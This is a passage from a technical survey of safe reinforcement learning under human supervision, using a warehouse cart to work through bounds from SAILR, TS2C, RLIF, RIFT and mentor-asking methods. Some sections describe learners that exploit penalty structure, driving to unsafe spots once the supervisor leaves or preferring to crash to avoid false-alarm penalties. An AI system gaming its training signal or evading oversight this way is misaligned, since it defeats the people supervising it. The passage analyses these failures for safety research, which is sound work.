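An intermediate line of the proof is less pessimistic. A cart that has already crashed can't crash again, so only its steps before a crash can add to the risk. This gives

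probability of failure ≤ ((1−γ)F₀ + σ + τ) / (1 − γ + σ + τ)

With τ = 0.01 and a backup that never fails, the bound is 0.5. A cart can reach this bound by taking an action at every step that uses the whole tolerance, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

The assumption about the supervisor is much weaker than a limit on e in every state. The backup only has to be safe from the starting point and may be unsafe from other states. It also doesn't have to perform the task well, so a worker who can only brake is enough.

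In exchange, the estimate F must be very accurate, and the supervisor must apply the rule without fail. An error of 0.01 in F can add about 2 to the bound through σ. Errors must stay below about 0.00025 to add no more than 0.05. If a human supervisor fails to block a forbidden action with probability κ per step, the same proof gives a bound that is larger by about κ/(1−γ), because a missed action can raise the failure probability by at most 1. With κ = 0.002, the increase is 0.2.

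Discounting also gives later failures less weight. With γ = 0.99, an accident 50 seconds into a run counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one. Covering an eight-hour shift requires an effective horizon of about 288,000 steps, and τ must then be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to add only 0.05 to the bound.

#### Ending the run at each intervention

SAILR trains the learner on a modified task, which the paper calls a surrogate. The surrogate is the same as the real task until the rule blocks one of the learner's actions, when the learner receives a reward of −1 and its run ends. In the real task, the backup then steers the cart to safety, but the learner's training data stops at the blocked action. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize the reward in the surrogate, without a separate safety mechanism.

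If the rule always leaves the learner an allowed action, an optimal policy for the surrogate never triggers it. Replacing a blocked action with an allowed one would avoid the penalty and could only add reward. An allowed action always exists if the backup chooses among the learner's own actions, because the least dangerous action is never more dangerous than the backup's average.

Without this condition, the penalty may fail to deter the learner. Suppose a high-reward aisle ends at a spot where the rule blocks every action. A cart that earns a reward of 0.9 per step for 30 steps on the way there gains more than it loses from a penalty of 1 at the end. It will keep driving to that spot after the supervisor leaves, when nobody can stop it.

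This is probably what happened in one of Wagener and colleagues' experiments. A simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, earned reward for speed and had to keep one of its links within a certain height range. One version of the rule checked only the link's predicted height after the next action. With this version, the robot never left the safe range in training but was consistently unsafe afterwards. Wagener and colleagues think the rule sometimes left the robot with no allowed action. Versions that planned several steps ahead were safe in both phases. All versions had far fewer violations in training than the standard safe-learning methods, and their returns after training were comparable to those of one of these methods.

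#### After the supervisor leaves

Suppose training finds a policy whose return in the surrogate is within ε of the best possible. Wagener and colleagues prove that, without the supervisor,

J(π*) − J(π_L) ≤ 2P/(1−γ) + ε

probability of failure ≤ F₀ + (σ + τ)/(1−γ) + ε

Here π* is any comparison policy, such as the best one, and P is the discounted probability that π* would trigger the rule at some point.

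The term 2P/(1−γ) bounds the return lost by training under the rule. The learner never observes what follows a blocked action, so it can't learn to match the best policy if that policy often needs such actions. If the best policy for the cart, with return 90, would trigger the rule with probability P = 0.05, the loss is at most 200 × 0.05 = 10, and the cart returns at least 80 − ε. The bound becomes vacuous once P reaches 0.45, where the term equals the full return of 90.

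The safety bound is useful only when ε is very small. The cart's return runs up to 100, so a learner within 2 points of the best surrogate return has done well, but ε = 2 makes the bound on the failure probability vacuous. A larger penalty could help. In a more general result in the paper, a penalty of R instead of 1 changes the last term of the safety bound to ε/R and the loss in return to (R + 1/(1−γ)) × P. With R = 100, an ε of 2 adds only 0.02 to the bound on the failure probability, and the loss in return is 200P, the same as in the published theorem. With R = 1, the loss is 101P, which the theorem rounds up to 200P.

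The safety bound holds because a policy that triggers the rule with probability p loses at least R × p in the surrogate compared with a policy that takes allowed actions instead. A policy within ε of the best therefore triggers the rule with probability at most ε/R. Removing the supervisor changes nothing in runs where the learner would never trigger the rule, so only the other runs can add to the failure probability. Estimating ε requires knowing the best possible return. An engineer who can't do that can instead estimate the trigger probability by counting how often the trained cart still triggers the rule.

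With F₀ = 0.01, τ = 0.0005, σ = 0, R = 100, ε = 2 and P = 0.02, the cart alone has an accident with discounted probability at most 0.08, and its return is at least 90 − 4 − 2 = 84. The return bound doesn't depend on the worker's return of 70, because the learner trains on the real reward.

The worker's skill still matters through P. Suppose the best policy takes a tight corner at a speed from which the worker could not stop safely. F is then high for that action, so the rule blocks it, even though the cart could learn to take the corner safely. With a better backup, the rule blocks fewer good actions. Wagener and colleagues prove that, among zero-tolerance rules that keep the failure probability as low as possible, the learner has the most room to explore when F and the backup come from the safest possible policy. They also show how to combine several backups by using the lowest of their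 estimates in each state and taking the action with the lowest combined estimate. For example, the warehouse could combine a worker's braking with an automatic emergency stop.

### Putting safety and reward in one value

Xue and colleagues fold safety into the value rule of TS2C instead of judging it separately. They subtract a cost c(s, a) from the reward, multiplied by a weight ν, and let the teacher intervene when the learner's action would lose more than τ of this combined value. Let C be the expected discounted cost of a policy, such as its number of collisions, and w the share of steps that the teacher drives. Then

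C(shared) ≤ C(teacher) + (1−w)τ/(ν(1−γ)) + (J(shared) − J(teacher))/ν

This follows from TS2C's lower bound on return, applied to the combined reward, after moving the costs to one side.

Suppose a collision costs the cart 100 points of return, so ν = 100. Driving alone, the worker would have an expected 0.05 discounted collisions. When sharing control with the cart, the worker drives 20% of the steps and uses τ = 0.05. If the two together return 70, the same as the worker alone, the bound on expected discounted collisions is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. If they return 90, the bound rises to 0.29.

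The safety guarantee gets weaker as the reward improves. The rule depends only on the combined total, and a short cut that gains 20 points while adding 0.2 collisions leaves that total unchanged, so the worker has no reason to block it. The bound is the same for a cart that gained the 20 points by driving better.

A larger weight tightens the bound, which is 0.074 when ν = 1,000 and the return is 90. But a loss of 0.05 in combined value could then come from a rise of 0.00005 in the expected number of collisions, and a value function fitted to driving data is unlikely to detect such a small change.

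Xue and colleagues argue that their safety bound is better than EGPO's because it grows linearly with the effective horizon, while EGPO's grows quadratically. But the quadratic growth comes from an unnecessary tolerance term in EGPO's bound, and the theoretical advantage disappears without it. TS2C had a lower training cost than EGPO in the driving simulator, but that result is evidence about the implemented methods, not the bounds.

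### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Ninety failures in 50 minutes may be acceptable if each one dents a shelf, but the failure rate must be much lower if a single failure is catastrophic, for instance because it kills someone. At a failure rate of 0.003 per step, the chance of getting through 30,000 steps without a failure is practically zero. To keep the chance of any failure over those steps below 5%, e + κ would have to be below 0.0000017.

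Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether a learner can meet such a standard when it decides for itself when to ask a supervisor, the mentor, for help. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor's action is carried out and the learner sees it. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner never observes the probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for both the total regret and the share of steps at which the learner asks to shrink to zero as the number of steps grows.

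In general, a learner cannot bound its unsafe actions during training unless it keeps asking its mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the fraction of steps on which it asks shrinks to zero, then in the worst case its regret can be arbitrarily large, and it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor never does.

The result holds even if the learner can transfer knowledge between similar situations, an assumption Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, if the learner takes the action the mentor would take in another situation, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

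An example shows why this isn't enough. Suppose the warehouse floor is one unit wide and consists of 10,000 narrow strips. In each strip the worker always steers left or always steers right, with no pattern from strip to strip. At every step, the cart is at a random position. Steering the wrong way causes a catastrophe with probability equal to the distance to the nearest strip where that direction would be right. This distance is at least 0.000025 on average. The example satisfies local generalization with L = 1.

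The cart drives for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, so it has no information about at least 9,000 strips. If it guesses on those, it steers the wrong way at about 45% of all steps. With a 0.000025 risk of catastrophe per wrong turn, the risks add up to 1,000,000 × 0.45 × 0.000025, or about 11, and the cart's chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000, compared with 100% for the worker. The same calculation applies whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, because the floor can then have many more strips than the cart asks questions and still far fewer than it takes steps.

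#### The condition that lifts the limit

The problem goes away if, in addition to local generalization, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless and the learner sees the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues prove this for two kinds of class. The first kind has finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes even if an opponent picks every situation. The second kind needs only finite VC dimension, but the result then assumes that the opponent picks a spread-out distribution from which the situations are drawn, rather than the situations themselves.

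In the example, any pattern of left and right is possible, so the VC dimension grows without bound as the number of strips grows. If the worker always steers left up to some point on the floor and right beyond it, the VC dimension is 1. The Littlestone dimension is still infinite, because an opponent can keep placing the cart between the last known "left" and the first known "right", where the answer is uncertain. If the positions are random, the cart lands in this gap less often as its questions narrow the gap.

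For classes of either kind, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and share of steps spent asking the mentor both go to zero as the period grows. It needs to know the class but not L. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the worker has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period, the cart's chance approaches 5% or less.

Here the learner decides when it needs help, so the supervisor doesn't have to judge when to intervene. This removes the miss rate κ, but the learner has to recognise an unfamiliar situation before it acts. The supervisor may act imperfectly but must follow a fixed policy and respond before the learner acts, which a worker who reacts late can't do.

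In this model, the learner and the mentor face the same sequence of situations. Comparing them this way can be misleading for a cart, because a cart that has driven into a dead end may do as well there as the worker would, although the worker would never have entered it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) instead compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting point on the mentor's own route. In that paper's setting, the system is never reset, and some states may be impossible to leave.

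No learner can guarantee high reward without help. In the paper's example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't know in advance which is which. With a mentor, local generalization and the usual conditions on the class of policies, the paper proves that both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help go to zero. The proof shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without modification.

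Plaut and colleagues also describe an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) in which the learner can outperform its mentor. If the mentor never takes an unsafe action and has some chance of taking the best one, the learner can approach the best possible reward. This result requires a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses about the world.

The 2025 theorem allows infinitely many states, but learning can be very slow. If n numbers describe a state, total regret over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps when n = 1 and about four million times as many when n = 10.

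## Checking consistency and reaction time

Most of the guarantees so far assume a supervisor who follows one rule throughout training, and those that protect the warehouse also need the rule to take effect at once. The table lists what each result requires. "Sets the standard" means the supervisor may be bad at the task, but the guarantee is relative to the supervisor's performance.

| Guarantee | Acting skill | Judgement | Consistency | Timing |
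|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, Stagger, OVI | sets the standard | not used | one fixed policy (deterministic for Stagger) | labels can come after the run |
| EIL | not used for the bound on its loss | quiet steps must be good enough | same standard every time | takeover as soon as the learner leaves the acceptable set |
| First-mistake learning | must show the right answer | exact | no misses, no false stops | stop at the first mistake |
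| RLIF | the supervisor's own policy must not deserve correction | sets the standard, up to τ | same q above ½ in every state | depends only on the current state and action |
| RIFT | not used | any, but poor judgement leaves more to the prior policy | fixed φ(s, a) | depends only on the current state and action |
| PPL | sets the standard | takeovers must mark real mistakes | corrections must stay right in the predicted states | takeover before the predicted states |
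| AggreVaTe, MAMBA | must finish runs from wherever the learner is | not used | fixed policies | the program picks the moment |
| TS2C, shared policy | sets the standard | accurate value function | tests every step | before the action takes effect |
| e + κ bound | unsafe with probability at most e, rescues included | notices unsafe actions | misses at most κ per step on average | before the unsafe action takes effect |
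| SAILR | safe from the starting point | accurate estimate of danger | never misses a forbidden action | before the action takes effect |
| Asking a mentor | sets the standard | not used, since the learner decides when to ask | fixed policy from a learnable class | answer before the learner acts |
| Correcting an expert's answers | errors must be predictable | not used | errors follow a fixed rule | answer before the learner commits |

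An engineer can work around a supervisor's poor acting skill by adding a reward, and can test the supervisor's judgement against a value function. Inconsistency and slow reactions are harder to avoid, because every human supervisor has some of both.

### Random errors

In RLIF's model, the supervisor intervenes on a bad action with probability q and on a good one with probability 1 − q. The learner tells them apart by the difference, 2q − 1, which is 0.9 at q = 0.95 and 0.1 at q = 0.55. At q = 0.5 the difference is zero, so the learner can't tell good actions from bad ones however many interventions it sees.

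The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the data needed grows as 1/(2q − 1)². Going from q = 0.95 to q = 0.55 makes the difference nine times smaller and so requires 81 times as much data. The increase can be even larger for a single action. At q = 0.95, the worker's response to one trial is right 95% of the time, while matching that accuracy at q = 0.55 takes a majority vote over about 270 trials.

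The sample-complexity bound of Luo and colleagues, K·C/((1−γ)³ε²), doesn't include this factor. Reliability appears in their proof only as 1/q, which is at most 2, so they drop it as a constant. They conclude that learning from interventions takes no more data than learning from the true reward. But ε is measured in the intervention reward, which a bad step lowers by only 2q − 1. To limit the cart to one bad step within the effective horizon, ε must be 0.9 at q = 0.95 and 0.1 at q = 0.55. With 1,000 states and C = 10, this raises the bound from about 12 billion steps to a trillion.

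Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, prove a similar result for a learner whose reward signal is randomly wrong. When the reward has two possible values, their bound on the amount of data grows as 1/(1 − m − f)². For the cart, m is the share of bad actions the worker lets pass and f is the share of good actions the worker interrupts. If both equal 1 − q, this is the same factor as before.

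The two rates are worth keeping separate because few people make both errors equally often. A worker who catches 40% of bad actions and interrupts 1% of good ones fails RLIF's condition that q exceed one half. But the two rates still differ by 0.39, so the learner needs about 6.6 times as much data as with a perfect worker, compared with 100 times at q = 0.55. Wang and colleagues prove their bound for a learner that can try any action in any state, as in a simulator.

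They also show how to correct the reward when the error rates are known. At q = 0.95, a step without an intervention counts as +0.056 and an intervention as −1.056, so the reward averages 0 for good actions and −1 for bad ones. At q = 0.55, the values are +4.5 and −5.5, so the corrected reward is still right on average but very noisy. In their experiments on five Atari games, the correction improved a standard algorithm's average score by 84.6% when 10% of rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were.

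The correction matters most when the cart can end its own run. At q = 0.95, a cart that drives perfectly still triggers a false alarm on one step in twenty, for a discounted total of about −5. A cart that crashes immediately gets about −1 if the program treats the crash as the end of the task, so the uncorrected penalty favors crashing over perfect driving. Luo and colleagues use rewards of 0 and −1 in the algorithm and 1 and 0 in the analysis. They treat the two versions as equivalent because they differ by a constant, but this holds only if the cart can't change the length of its run.

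#### Misses and false alarms in a simulated test

When the supervisor can only stop the run, a miss lowers the average penalty for a bad action, but good actions still go unpunished. A false alarm ends the run, so the learner never sees the states that would have followed.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tests both on the lunar lander. When the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT still landed 95% of the time, while RLIF's success rate fell from 66% to 20%. RIFT was more sensitive to false alarms. It landed 85% of the time when 95% of otherwise good runs contained a false alarm, and 61% of the time when 99% did, which was no better than RLIF.

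A small error rate per step can produce error rates that high over a whole run. If a cart's runs last 100 steps, a false-alarm rate of 3% per step means that 95% of runs contain a false alarm. At q = 0.95, the per-step rate is 5% and 99.4% of runs contain one. An engineer who lets the worker stop runs should therefore worry about false alarms first, although misses matter more for safety.

### Errors that depend on the state

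More data averages out random errors, but it makes the learner more confident in errors that the supervisor repeats in the same place. If a rack blocks the worker's view of one corner, bad driving there never triggers an intervention, no matter how many runs pass through it. If the cart spends 5% of its time in that corner and each bad action can lose up to u = 5, the loss can reach 100 × 0.05 × 5 = 25 points of return.

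False alarms can also depend on the state. Suppose the worker is nervous in a narrow aisle and interrupts one in twenty good steps there but none elsewhere. A 20-step drive through the aisle then causes one takeover on average, and the cart learns to avoid the aisle.

Wang and colleagues assume the same error rates everywhere. They cite a result by Everitt and colleagues to explain that some assumption is necessary because a reward signal that can err in any way can mislead every learner.

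An engineer can estimate the random errors without knowing which verdicts were right, by showing the worker the same recorded clips twice, some weeks apart. If misses and false alarms are equally likely and each verdict is independently right with probability q, the two verdicts on a clip agree with probability A = q² + (1 − q)², so (2q − 1)² = 2A − 1. Agreement of 90.5% gives q = 0.95, and agreement of 60% gives q = 0.72. At q = 0.72, the learner needs five times as much data as with a perfect worker.

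This test can't detect errors that depend on the state, because the worker makes the same mistake both times. To find those errors, a second person has to review the clips slowly, preferably from camera angles the worker didn't have.

Corrective actions also need checking, because PPL and HACO both train the learner to rank the supervisor's action above the action it replaced. In *Q-OIL*'s human study, the human's action had the higher value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. If the rest were random errors, the learner would need between 6 and 770 times as much data as with perfect rankings. The errors probably aren't all random, since people sometimes correct a robot towards a different strategy. Many may also be between actions of nearly equal value, because a single step rarely changes the value much.

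#### Written procedures

Written instructions are one way to make operators more consistent. Zhao and colleagues noticed in their robot experiments that the timing of interventions significantly affected how training converged, particularly for two earlier methods, ConRFT and HIL-SERL. Their procedure tells the operator to complete the task by hand for the first three to five runs. After that, the operator lets the robot explore within safety limits until the run times out, even if it goes badly off course. If the robot fails five runs in a row, the operator completes the next one by hand. Zhao and colleagues concede that operators can't follow this procedure strictly.

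The procedure makes the operator more predictable, but it also makes the decision to intervene depend on how many runs have failed. So if the operator doesn't intervene at a step in an exploration run, that doesn't mean they approved of the action. EIL would label such steps as good, and RLIF would leave them unpenalised. The procedure suits Zhao and colleagues' method better, because that method also learns from a task reward.

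### Supervisors who change

The worker may become more skilled with the remote control over the months, or pay less attention as the cart improves.

For methods that learn from labels, Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, extend the regret argument behind DAgger to a supervisor who changes from round to round. They measure the learner against the labels that the last supervisor would have given. The loss is the squared distance between the learner's action and the label, and the regret is at most the ordinary regret plus

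4δ × (sum over rounds of the average distance between that round's labels and the last supervisor's)

where δ is the largest distance between any two actions. Moving a label by some distance changes the squared loss by at most 2δ times that distance. The label affects both the learner's loss and the loss of the comparison policy, which gives the factor of 4.

If the labels converge, the average extra regret per round shrinks to zero. Suppose the cart's steering command ranges from −1 to 1, so δ = 2, and the worker's labels start 0.5 away from their final values, with the distance halving every ten rounds. The extra regret then averages at most 0.6 per round over 100 rounds and 0.06 over 1,000, compared with a maximum loss of 4.

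The same argument applies to DAgger's disagreement rate. The bound on the rate rises by at most twice the average share of labels that the worker would now give differently. With u = 5 and runs of 100 steps, if the worker would now give 1% of the labels differently, the guaranteed return can fall by 2 × 0.01 × 5 × 100 = 10 points. The engineer can avoid this loss by asking the worker to relabel the old states.

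The theorem requires the labels to converge but not to improve, and Balakrishna and colleagues treat improvement as a separate assumption. If a worker becomes careless and stays careless, the labels still converge, but the guarantee then compares the learner with the careless worker. The supervisor in the paper's experiments was a planning program that improved as it received more of the learner's data. The learner kept up with it on two simulated arm tasks and on a surgical robot, but no human supervisor took part.

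Low regret doesn't guarantee good driving either. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) points out that this kind of regret can shrink however badly the policies perform when they run. It compares them with the best single policy over all the states seen in training, which may itself be poor. Balakrishna and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee, which compares each round's policy with the best policy for that round's own states. It assumes that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the cart's routes, which is doubtful near the edge of a loading dock.

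None of these results covers a supervisor whose criteria for intervening change over time. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on a quantity called recoverability regret. The bound concerns interventions and a target that changes during training, but the interventions are extra attempts that a program starts partway through a language model's answer. No supervisor takes over, so the result is useful only as an analogy. The regret includes the total amount of change in the target, so the average regret shrinks only if the change slows down.

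#### A worker who relaxes

Training can become more dangerous as the cart improves if the worker pays less attention. In the earlier example, the cart became ten times safer and κ fell from 0.002 to 0.0002 because the worker stayed alert, missing only 2% of the unsafe actions. If the worker gets bored and misses 30%, κ rises to 0.003, which is higher than at the start. The improvement is cancelled out once the worker misses 20%.

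Fewer interventions may also mean that the learner learns less. Li and colleagues had supervisors try two styles with HACO, frequent short takeovers and rare long ones. The car trained with rare takeovers completed 40% of test drives, compared with 83% for HACO's usual result. They ran the comparison only once because human time was limited.

The share of steps that the human drove fell gradually during HACO's training. A falling share may mean that the learner is improving or that the supervisor is paying less attention, and the training log alone isn't enough to tell which. Li and colleagues could tell because they also tested the car on new roads without a supervisor.

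A change in the worker's tolerance also makes old data unreliable. RLIF reuses every step it has recorded, so if the worker becomes stricter, old steps where the worker didn't intervene still count as acceptable. Late in training, an engineer can show the worker a few dozen early clips again and relabel or discard the old data if the worker's verdicts have changed.

### Late interventions

In RLIF's robot experiments, the robot received ten commands a second and each run lasted at most 50 steps. RLIF penalises only the step before a takeover, so if the operator needed half a second (five steps) to react, the penalty applied to a step four steps after the one that prompted the takeover.

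Reinforcement learning can sometimes handle this, because a penalty also lowers the value of the earlier steps that led to it. If the cart turns towards a shelf and is still heading for it when the expert takes over half a second later, the penalty applies to heading for the shelf but also lowers the value of the turn. This may be why RLIF worked on the robot.

The method fails when the evidence of the mistake has disappeared by the time the worker reacts. If the cart swerves past a person and is back in the middle of the aisle, driving straight, when the worker takes over, the penalty falls on driving straight down the middle. A cart that never swerved passes through the same state, so the learner assigns the same future penalty to swerving and to not swerving, even with many more runs.

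The theorems for RLIF and RIFT don't apply here as stated, because they assume the intervention depends only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GAINS, note that researchers have studied imperfect corrective actions much more than imperfect timing, even though human signals are often late when a robot acts many times a second.

#### Moving the penalty or adding history

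If the delay is always five steps, the simplest remedy is to move the penalty back to the step that caused it. The program should leave out the steps between the mistake and the takeover, because nobody knows whether the worker would have objected to them. If the delay varies, the program can label a window of steps as bad, as EIL does, but this will include some harmless steps.

The more general remedy is to treat recent history as part of the state. If the state includes the last five states and actions, an intervention that responds to any of them is again a function of the current state, and the theorems for RLIF and RIFT apply. Adding just the last five actions is enough only if the program can compute the earlier states from them and the current state.

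The extra data required is a much larger problem. With nine possible steering commands, five past actions alone multiply the number of states by 9⁵ = 59,049, and RLIF's bound on the data grows by the same factor. If the delay can last up to eight steps, the factor is 43 million. A neural network may need far less extra data, because it can learn that most of the history is irrelevant, but the theorem no longer gives a useful figure. Adding history also doesn't address the harm the cart does before the worker reacts.

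#### Supervisors who wait for errors to add up

An expert who reacts quickly can still intervene late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) assumes that the expert has an internal cost for each action and takes over when the accumulated cost passes a threshold, so a higher threshold delays the intervention. With a threshold of 0.4, the worker stops a cart that loses 0.02 per step after about 20 steps, and one that loses 0.1 per step after about four.

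A supervisor of this kind can still support a good guarantee. Suppose lost value is measured with the worker's own value function, the running total resets to zero after each takeover, and takeovers are at least 50 steps apart. The cart can then lose about 0.4 in each stretch between takeovers. With discounting, all the stretches together count as about 2.5 full ones, so by the performance-difference lemma the cart and worker together return at least about 69. The value rule with τ = 0.05 guaranteed only 65.

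In principle, adding one number to the state, the accumulated cost, would make the theorems apply again, but only the expert knows that number.

#### Softening the penalty

HACO penalizes only the first step of a takeover. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the car's action and the human's, with steering and acceleration as the two coordinates. It is 0 if the actions point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. This helps when the human takes over late and the car is already acting to avoid the danger, because the penalty is smaller when the two actions are close.

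If the cart is already braking when the worker takes over by remote control and brakes, the cart receives no penalty. When Li and colleagues used a constant penalty instead, the car never left its starting point, but they ran that version only once.

The method avoids penalizing a cart that has corrected its mistake, but it does not shift the penalty to the step that caused the takeover. It also ignores the strength of an action. A cart that brakes gently while the worker brakes as hard as possible receives no penalty, even if gentle braking would have caused an accident. Li and colleagues don't prove a guarantee for this penalty.

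#### A test with simulated delay

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tests late stops on the lunar lander by applying each stop a fixed number of steps after the action that triggered it. If the run ends first, the stop falls on the last step.

| Delay in steps | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 4 | 46% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
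| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results for delays of up to 16 steps are uncertain by around 20 percentage points, so the differences among them mean little, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. RIFT was unaffected. A stop that comes 64 steps late carries little information about the action that caused it, so RIFT's prior policy probably accounts for much of its robustness. The test doesn't show how RIFT would do with a weak prior and a slow human. The simulated delay was also constant, which is easier to learn from than a person's varying reactions.

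### Hazards that develop faster than the reaction

The e + κ bound still holds with a slow supervisor, because κ counts every unsafe action that gets through, whatever the reason. But κ can be much larger than one would expect from how attentive the supervisor is.

Suppose the cart proposes an unsafe action at a share h of steps. In a share v of these cases, the danger becomes unavoidable before any person could react, and the worker misses a share m of the rest. Then

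κ = h × (v + (1 − v) × m)

With h = 0.1, m = 0.02 and v = 0, κ is 0.002, as before. If one hazard in ten is too fast (v = 0.1), κ rises to 0.0118. With e = 0.001, the bound for 30,000 steps then rises from 90 unsafe steps to 384. A worker who never missed a slow hazard would lower the bound only to 330.

Below κ = h × v, a better worker can't help, so the engineer has to make the hazards slower or let a program react to them. At 2 m/s, the cart travels 1 metre during a half-second reaction and, if it brakes at 2 m/s², another metre before it stops. The worker can't stop it in time if a person steps out within 2 metres. At 1 m/s, the stopping distance falls to 0.75 metres.

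A slow reaction can also cause a failure to be counted under the wrong term. A rescue that comes just too late counts towards e, but if the worker reacts one step later still, the same failure counts towards κ. The sum of e and κ is therefore more reliable than either term alone.

SAILR requires the supervisor to block a forbidden action before it takes effect, and a late reaction violates this requirement. The proof still gives a useful bound if the danger rises slowly. Suppose the cart and worker average one takeover per effective horizon, the worker reacts five steps (half a second) late, and each of those steps adds at most 0.01 to the probability of failure. The bound on that probability then rises by at most 0.05. If each step can add 0.2, the bound rises by 1 and becomes vacuous, so the worker has to respond to where the cart will be in half a second, with a margin for error.

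### Measuring the supervisor in a pilot

An engineer can estimate most of these quantities before training starts by staging hazards. The cart drives normally, and at random moments a program makes it do something that looks unsafe but isn't, such as steering towards a foam box. The log records when the hazard began, when the worker took over and when it would have been too late. A hazard counts as missed if the worker didn't take over in time, whether from inattention or a slow reaction.

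If the worker misses none of n hazards, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 1,000 staged hazards, the limit is about 0.003 with no misses, 0.0047 with one and 0.0063 with two.

The miss rate is per hazard, while κ is per step. If the cart creates a hazard at one step in a hundred, a miss rate of 0.003 gives κ = 0.00003. Over 30,000 steps, the cart creates 300 hazards and the worker misses at most 0.9 of them on average. The pilot doesn't measure e, so the engineer should also count how often the worker's own actions are unsafe after a takeover.

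A pilot can't show that e + κ is below 0.0000017, the standard worked out earlier for fatal accidents over 30,000 steps. Even if e were zero, the miss rate would have to be below about 0.00017. Showing that would take some 17,500 staged hazards without a miss, or nearly 300 hours of testing at one hazard a minute.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real work. A worker who sees a hazard every minute is probably more alert than one who sees one an hour, so the staged hazards should be rare and unannounced, and should include fast ones. A thousand trials with one worker provide little evidence about other workers. Even if ten workers all pass, up to 26% of workers in general could still be unreliable.

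The engineer needs the whole distribution of reaction times. Even if the average is half a second, one reaction in twenty may take more than a second, and those slow reactions are the ones that end in a collision. Varying the severity of the hazards shows what kind of delay the worker has. If the worker takes equally long to react to mild and severe hazards, a fixed reaction time is the better model. If mild hazards take much longer, the worker is probably waiting for errors to add up, as the participants in *Q-OIL* seemed to do.

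Ordinary driving between the staged hazards gives the false-alarm rate f. The worker may also let through actions that are bad but not dangerous, so estimating m for the learning signal requires staging some of those too, such as an unnecessary detour. The worker's random errors then multiply the amount of data needed by roughly 1/(1 − m − f)².

The engineer should repeat a smaller version of the pilot as the cart improves. For example, 100 staged hazards can test whether a worker's miss rate has risen from 2% to 10%. If the engineer concludes that it has risen after six or more misses, that conclusion will be wrong less than 2% of the time when the rate is still 2%, and the test will overlook a rise to 10% about 6% of the time.
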